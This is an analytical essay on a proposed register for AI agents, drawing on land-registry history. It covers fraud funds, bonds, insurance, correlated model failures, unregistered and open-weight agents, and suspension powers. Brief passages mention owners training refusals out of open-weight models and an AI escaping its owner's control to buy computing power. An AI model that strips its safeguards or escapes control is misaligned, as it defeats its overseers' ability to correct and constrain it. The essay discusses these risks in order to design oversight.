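Suppose the register holds a million agents, and each year the registry misses an impostor in one of every 20,000 entries. If each of these 50 impostors defrauds one supplier of £50,000, the fund pays £2.5 million a year, ignoring the supplier's 10% share. An annual fee of £2.50 per agent would cover this. The £2.5 million is close to the £2.44 million HM Land Registry paid on claims of every kind in 2025-26, but the fraud rate here is invented, and fraudulently registering an agent may be much easier than forging the sale of a house.

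The number of frauds would vary by chance. If frauds were independent of one another, a fund with £3.6 million at the start of each year, enough for 72 claims, could pay every claim in more than 99% of years. A smaller register, with 20,000 agents and the same fee, would collect £50,000 a year, enough for one claim, and expect one fraud. There would be two or more frauds in about 26% of years, and then the fund could not pay everyone in full.

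An impostor's agent can also do more damage than a forger like Frank, who had to find a buyer for one house. If each false agent ordered from 20 suppliers before anyone noticed, the yearly cost would be £50 million, or £50 per registered agent. The registry could prevent this by capping its guarantee at £50,000 per entry. Each supplier would reserve part of the guarantee before shipping, and once all of it was reserved, the next supplier would know that shipping was a risk.

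### Bonds

Instead of using a shared fund, the registry could ask each owner to put up money, as in Werbach's top tier, where a smart contract would administer the bond. If each of the million owners had to deposit £50,000 in cash for an agent, they would lock up £50 billion to cover losses of £2.5 million a year. If that money could have earned 4% elsewhere, each owner would give up £2,000 a year, compared with paying £2.50 into the shared fund. A surety company would charge much less than £2,000 for a guarantee if it expected few owners to default, but an owner with weak finances might not find a company willing to back it.

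A £50,000 bond would make a single £50,000 fraud pointless, since the impostor would forfeit as much as it stole, but it would not deter an impostor who planned to defraud 20 suppliers. Bonds are better for cases where the entry is correct but the owner cannot or will not pay, such as an A-corp with £100 in the bank.

*Insured Agents* (Hu, 2025) proposes that an insurer put up the stake on the agent's behalf. The insurer would earn premiums but lose the stake if someone proved that the agent had misbehaved, so it would have a reason to investigate the agent first. A program that simply holds the owner's deposit does not investigate the agent.

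Someone still has to decide whether the agent misbehaved. According to the American Arbitration Association's *identity trust and the legal foundations of agentic commerce*, many people misunderstand smart contracts, partly because the name implies abilities the technology lacks. A program can release the bond when an arbitrator signs a decision, but it can't determine by itself whether Finch consented to an entry or whether the coffee machines arrived broken.

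### What does AI insurance cover now?

Private insurers already offer some cover for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with a total of 26 insurance products, existing policy types and exclusions. Leung and colleagues found or inferred a position from public material for 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of these, 52.7% appeared to be covered, 19.7% were excluded and 27.5% were unclear. These figures rely largely on what insurers advertise, which may be more generous than the contracts. Leung and colleagues treat the share covered as an upper limit. They also give every combination the same weight, so a rare threat counts as much as a common one.

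Two specialist firms sell cover: Armilla advertises up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. Other insurers are reducing their cover. Since January 2026, American insurers that use Verisk's standard forms have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and W. R. Berkley has filed a broader exclusion of its own.

Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. A business with such a policy may not learn whether it has cover until it makes a claim. Some insurers, including CFC, have begun adding explicit AI cover to technology policies, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

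Trout works for AIUC, which gains if businesses think they need special insurance. AIUC also certifies the agents it insures, so unlike most assurance firms, it can lose money when a certificate is wrong. But it also earns more by approving more customers.

None of this would be certain to help the wholesaler. If Finch has AI liability insurance, it covers what Finch's own agents do, not what the impostor's agent does. The wholesaler would have to claim on its own crime policy. Leung and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI-generated content counts as a "direct" communication under such policies. They add that when criminals use a fake video of an executive, one policy may cover the response to the incident while the victim disputes coverage for the stolen money under another. In a similar fraud in 2024, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million after criminals cloned an executive's face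 and voice for a video call.

Insurance is more useful when a correctly registered agent causes harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for some harms. A registry could refuse to activate an entry until the owner proved they were insured. Premiums may be hard to set because agents' abilities are growing too quickly for last year's claims to be a good guide to next year's. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months, and they suggest that insurers rely more on regular tests of the agents.

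### Registry liability and state indemnity

The registry should pay for mistakes in the work only it can do, such as recording the wrong filing time, failing to publish notice that a key was stolen, or confirming a consent that Finch never gave. But a private registry might have few assets or disclaim liability in its terms of use. If its liability were unlimited, it might turn away small or foreign applicants because they are harder to check.

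A state can pay much larger claims than a registry can, and people can rely on the state's promise even if the registry closes. But taxpayers could end up paying for the registry's careless checks. It seems best for owners to pay for what their own agents do, with insurance or a bond if they have little money, and for the registry to pay for its own mistakes from its fees. The state would then pay only when claims against the registry exceeded a fixed amount.

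### When one flaw affects thousands of entries

The £3.6 million fund was large enough only because the frauds were independent. Suppose no impostor gets through in a normal year, but once every 40 years a bug in the registry's software lets in 2,000 over a weekend. The average is still 50 frauds a year and the fee is still £2.50, but the fund must pay out £100 million at once.

Something similar happened to website certificates in 2011, when an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued them, and created more than 500 false ones, including one for Google. Browser makers stopped trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates, including the genuine ones, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

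Even if every entry in an AI register were accurate and every supplier knew whom to sue, the insurers behind AI agents could still all face claims at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so a flaw in one of those models could make thousands of agents misbehave on the same day.

Leung and colleagues found no public insurance product that covers this kind of loss across many policyholders. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers may be able to absorb one customer's very large loss but can't readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Trout and colleagues are optimistic about AI insurance in general but advise insurers to exclude failures of upstream models for now. Finch's policy could therefore exclude a failure for which thousands of other businesses are claiming at the same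 time.

For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues suggest several layers of cover. Private insurers would pay first, followed perhaps by a mutual fund owned by AI developers and by catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Governments would cover the rest. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the law's present version, American nuclear plant operators buy private insurance and must all contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than the insurance covers.

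It is better to arrange such a backstop in advance. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers withdrew cover for terrorism, and construction projects and airlines stopped until governments stepped in. Suppliers would be just as unwilling to trust a register that had admitted 2,000 impostors and could not compensate people for the losses they caused. If the fund held £3.6 million and faced £100 million in claims, a wholesaler that had lost £50,000 would receive £1,800.

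## How can an AI register stay complete and current?

*Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. Other surveys give higher or lower figures, depending on the question. In a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees, 76% had used AI tools they found themselves, though some of their employers may not have minded (Human Resources Director, *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*, 2026). Okta, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, says 52% of workers use AI tools their employer hasn't approved.

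The figure is lower for agents. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) reports that 29% of employees said they used unsanctioned agents for work. Okta and Microsoft both sell products that address this problem, so they have a reason to exaggerate it. But even if the true share were a third of that, a register would miss many agents. If the manager of one Finch café signs up for an agent to order milk without telling head office, head office can't register it, and the manager probably has no authority to make Finch answer for it.

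People who run downloaded open-weight models are harder to reach, because no AI company can see what they do with their copies. These models are now months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate of four to seven months from a UK government institute. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general capability between January and May 2026.

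Hadfield wrote that open-weight models fall below the proposed registration threshold because they are considerably smaller than GPT-4. This is no longer a good reason to leave them out. Kimi K2.5, the open model that Cursor built on, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, little more than a quarter of GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵. But it scores 148 on Epoch AI's capability index, while two 2023 versions of GPT-4 score 122 and 126, so a threshold based on size would miss a model far more capable than GPT-4. Some open-weight models have also taken more computation than GPT-4, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

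Foreign developers might ignore the registry, and some agents would finish their work before anyone could process an application. Finally, some people, such as fraudsters, would stay off the register on purpose, even if low fees and simple forms persuaded others like the café manager to register.

### A duty to check

Hadfield's main remedy is to penalize businesses that buy AI services without checking that the model is registered. Employers already face penalties if they fail to check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country, as do banks that lend to a company without checking that it is registered. The government would not have to find every developer, because customers would do much of the checking. Foreign developers would also have to register if they wanted to sell in the country.

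Arbel and colleagues doubt that the market would achieve this by itself, because an agent can lie about who it works for and sometimes both buyer and seller want secrecy. They would put duties on agents as well as on the businesses that deal with them. Their proposed penalties include barring unregistered agents from the legitimate financial system and prosecution for presenting false credentials.

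How well this works depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a wholesaler would make £200 on an order from an unregistered agent and risks a £5,000 fine. Refusing the order makes financial sense only if the chance of a fine is above 4%. A supermarket chain that expects regular inspections will refuse, but a market trader may assume that nobody will check. Putting the duty on banks and card companies would be easier, because there are fewer of them and they already check their customers' identities.

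Arbel and colleagues expect each check to add a delay of 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, which doesn't matter for a coffee order. It could matter for models if software checks a model's registration every time it sends a request, as Hadfield suggests it might. If Finch's agent makes 1,000 requests one after another to do the accounts, checks of 0.2 seconds each add more than three minutes. The registry could instead issue a signed pass that lasts an hour, which the customer's software can verify without contacting the registry. This would remove almost all of the delay, but a model could keep working for up to an hour after being suspended.

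A bigger difficulty is that a seller may not know the customer is an agent. Arbel and colleagues would not ask people to identify themselves any more than they do now, so an agent that fills in an ordinary web form with a person's card details can pass as that person. Making everyone prove they are human would close this gap, but Hadfield and colleagues warn about this kind of friction. The duty is therefore most practical where customers already must identify themselves, such as when opening a bank account.

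Strict checks may also drive agents to systems without them. Hadfield and colleagues worry that an agent without access to ordinary payments would turn to cryptocurrency, where anyone can open a wallet without identification and nobody can reverse a payment. They suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly tells them to use it. This would help with ordinary agents, but the owner of an open-weight model can train the refusal out. Arbel and colleagues mention a public copy of an OpenAI open-weight model with most of its safeguards removed.

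An agent funded by cryptocurrency still needs a computer to run on, so companies that rent out computing power are also well placed to check registration. Their checks would not stop someone who runs an agent on their own hardware. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year or less. A duty to verify registration can make it inconvenient for an unregistered agent to do business with banks and large companies, but it can't get every agent registered.

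### Contracts made by unregistered agents

Suppose Finch's unregistered agent agrees to buy coffee from a wholesaler for £4,000, and the market price then falls to £3,000. If the law treats the contract as void, Finch can refuse the delivery and buy the coffee elsewhere. If the price had risen, Finch would have kept quiet and accepted the delivery. A rule intended to punish Finch would let it choose which contracts to keep, and the wholesaler would bear the loss.

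Arbel and colleagues say that a seller of computing power would get legal protections when dealing with an A-corp but not with an unregistered agent. They want to make it harder for an AI that has escaped its owner's control to buy what it needs to run. Withholding protections is reasonable when the seller is a large cloud company that could have checked and chose not to, but it is unfair to a small shop that had no way of knowing its customer was an agent, or to a wholesaler that checked and was deceived by a forged credential.

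Most American states have a better rule for companies. A company that does business in another state without registering there generally can't sue in that state's courts until it registers, but its contracts remain valid and the other side can sue on them. The same rule would work for agents. The wholesaler could make Finch pay the £4,000, but Finch could not sue over a late delivery until it had registered the agent and paid any penalty.

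A wholesaler that skipped a required check should pay a fine but keep its claim against Finch. Otherwise Finch, which also broke the rules, would get free coffee. If both sides knew that the agent was unregistered and wanted to hide the deal, a court could reasonably refuse to help either of them. None of these rules will help a wholesaler that can't find out whose agent it dealt with.

### Keeping entries up to date

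A study in St Lucia found that 15 years after land registration, 28% of the titles in a sample of 60 were in the names of dead people. O'Connor, who cites the study in IPRA-CINDER's land registration review, adds that landholders generally overestimated the cost of registering a change and underestimated the benefit.

England filled much of its land register by making people register when they bought land. An AI registry could likewise require registration when someone first connects an agent to a bank account or payment card. The bank is checking the customer's identity anyway, and its software could send the details to the registry. If the café manager connected the milk-ordering agent to a Finch card, the bank would ask head office to confirm the connection, and head office would learn that the agent existed. All copies of the agent could share one entry, however briefly each ran.

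Changes to an entry should be free or nearly free. If Finch had to pay £5 to report each change to its agent's model, instructions or spending limit, two changes a week would cost it £520 a year, and it might stop reporting the small ones. A yearly fee for each agent could raise the same money without discouraging updates.

The law can also give someone a reason to report changes. O'Connor compares rules for people who have occupied registered land for years without owning it. In some places, the registered owner automatically loses the title after a fixed period. Nobody then has a better claim than the occupier, so the occupier has little reason to apply for registration and the register stays wrong. Since 2002, English law has let the registered owner block an occupier's application. An owner who then fails to recover the land within two years can't block a second application, so the owner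 has a reason to settle the matter.

The seller of an agent could remain responsible for it until the buyer accepts the register entry. If Finch sold its purchasing agent to another café chain, it would report the sale promptly to avoid paying for that chain's coffee orders. But this rule would not help if Finch had gone out of business.

A provisional entry could let people start quickly. When an owner in England can't produce the deeds, the registry can register a weaker "possessory" title and upgrade it after 12 years. An AI registry could do something similar, but upgrade the entry within days. Finch's agent could begin with an entry that confirms only its key, and suppliers could ask it to pay in advance. The registry would add Finch's name and the credit limit once Finch confirmed them. Provisional entries should expire quickly, or many owners would never complete them.

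Legal benefits like those Werbach proposes may attract owners whom inspectors would never find, but the riskiest owners may register first. In Trinidad and Tobago, most applicants for voluntary registration wanted to fix a doubtful title or defend one. Limited liability would similarly appeal most to owners who expected their agents to cause losses, so it should require a bond or insurance.

Land titles don't normally expire, but some other public filings do. In the United States, a lender's notice that a bakery's ovens secure its loan usually lapses after five years unless the lender renews it. AI agents change faster. If 2% of them were sold or switched off each month without anyone telling the registry, 38% of the original entries would be wrong after two years. If each entry expired after three months unless its owner confirmed it, and owners answered honestly, about 3% of entries would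 be wrong on an average day.

Renewal must require some human attention, because a program that renewed the entry automatically would keep doing so after everyone had forgotten the agent. But a missed email shouldn't leave Finch's cafés without coffee, so owners need several warnings and a short grace period. The registry should also archive expired entries, since victims may discover the harm long after the agent has gone.

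Random audits would show how accurate the entries are. If about one entry in ten were wrong, a sample of 400 would give the error rate to within about three percentage points, even on a register of a million agents. But such an audit can't find agents missing from the register. To find those, auditors have to start from a source outside it, as Galiani and Schargrodsky did when they visited plots in San Francisco Solano and asked who owned them. Auditors of an AI register could take a random sample of the orders wholesalers receive from agents and check how many of those agents are registered.

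### Who should operate the register?

A public registry can answer to the courts and offer state-backed compensation, but it may be slow, as the long waits at HM Land Registry show. Australia has tried private operators. In 2017 New South Wales leased its land registry to a group of investment fund managers for 35 years, for A$2.6 billion. The Conversation reported that the state's premier had promised greater efficiency, while critics worried about transparency, security of title and lost government revenue. The article suggested that Torrens, who believed in free markets, might have approved, but only if transfers stayed quick, safe and cheap.

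A private operator has a reason to spend less on checks, because the savings come immediately and any fraud claims come later. Landowners in New South Wales can't choose another register, so competition won't force the operator to check carefully. The state still guarantees their titles, so taxpayers could bear some of the cost of poor checks. A private AI registry should therefore have to pay for its own mistakes, at least up to a limit.

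Australia has also changed who can file a transfer. Keenan (2023), in *The Transfer of What?*, describes PEXA, an online platform where lawyers and banks exchange the documents and money for land sales. State governments set up PEXA as a company and let the major banks buy shares. Only subscribers can use the platform, and they need A$20 million of insurance against professional mistakes, so landowners can no longer file their own transfers. When New South Wales abolished paper certificates of title in 2021, it also allowed the registry to assume that whoever files a transfer is authorized to do so. Keenan argues that this moved the risk of fraud from the public registry to the subscribers and their insurers.

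One argument for this is that the seller's lawyer can ask for identification, while the registry never meets the seller. But if a few large AI companies owned the platform for registering agents and set similar insurance requirements, a small developer might have to file through a competitor.

In 2019 Australia's land registrars announced their support for competition between platforms like PEXA, which prepare and send transfers. Each state would still have only one register, which is safer than having registers compete. If five AI registries competed for Finch's business, the one with the weakest identity checks could be the cheapest and quickest. Suppliers would have to work out which registries to trust, and an agent suspended from one could join another.

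In a federation, separate registries would follow common standards and recognise one another's entries. Countries will need some arrangement like this, because an agent may deal with suppliers in several of them on the same day. Arbel and colleagues note that countries already recognise one another's companies, though they expect an agreement on agents to take time. The danger is that the most careless member's mistakes can harm everyone, as happened when the break-in at DigiNotar led to a false certificate for Google. Each registry should therefore pay for losses caused by its own false entries and tell the others immediately when it suspends an agent.

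Some proposals avoid a central operator by using a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy so that nobody can secretly change an old entry. Werbach favours using one to register agents. In his IPRA-CINDER article, Arruñada argues that a blockchain might replace deed recording, which mainly dates and stores documents, though a public authority would still have to decide what the entries prove. He thinks it is much less suitable for title registration, where the registry has to check that a transfer respects everyone else's rights in the land. A Swedish project in 2016 proposed a blockchain for the steps leading up to a sale, but the land registry would still decide whether to register it, at least initially.

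Arruñada's argument applies equally to agents. If an impostor registers an agent in Finch's name, the blockchain will preserve the false entry. It can prove when the impostor filed the entry and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether Finch agreed. Arbel and colleagues also advise against using a blockchain for A-corps. Blockchain systems are usually designed to work without governments and keep users anonymous, while A-corps are meant to let governments link agents to people.

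A registry can get the main benefit of a blockchain more simply by publishing its entries, or their hashes, in a log that outsiders copy. Website certificates have worked this way since the DigiNotar affair, and a company can search the logs for certificates that someone has obtained in its name. The best arrangement is probably one public register in each country, with such a log, and private firms that compete to check applicants' identities and pay if they make a mistake.

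### Privacy and suspension

A register of agents could reveal a lot about ordinary business. If suppliers contacted the registry before each of Finch's 50 daily orders, the registry would soon know everyone Finch bought from. Signed passes avoid this because a supplier can check one without contacting the registry.

Arbel and colleagues compare the owner's privacy to that of someone paying by card. The shop learns that the card is valid, and the bank reveals the customer's identity only if a legal process forces it to. This works for small purchases paid for immediately, but less well when someone has a £300 claim against an unknown owner, because the claimant won't spend £1,000 on a court order to get a name. The registry could solve this by forwarding legal papers to the owner and releasing the name if the owner doesn't respond.

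The power to suspend an entry needs more safeguards. In an ordinary dispute, the registry should tell the owner what the complaint is and allow time to answer before acting, as HM Land Registry does when someone applies to correct a title. Two or three weeks' notice would be too long if an agent were emptying bank accounts, so in an emergency the registry should be able to suspend the entry before hearing from the owner. It should then give its reasons the same day and lift the suspension after perhaps 72 hours unless an independent tribunal extends it.

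The registry should also suspend as little as possible. If Finch's purchasing agent starts ordering too much coffee, the registry could stop it from placing new orders but leave existing ones in force, so that a wholesaler whose lorry is already on its way still gets paid. Suspending the model behind the agent would affect every other business that uses it. If 10,000 businesses each lost £500 a day, a mistaken suspension would cost them £5 million a day, so suspending a model should require more evidence and allow a faster appeal.

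Competitors might abuse the complaints process. A rival café could report Finch's agent as fraudulent just before Christmas, hoping the registry would suspend it. In New South Wales, Australia, a person who blocks a land sale by lodging a caveat without reasonable cause may have to compensate the owner. An AI registry could require complainants to identify themselves and make them liable on the same terms.
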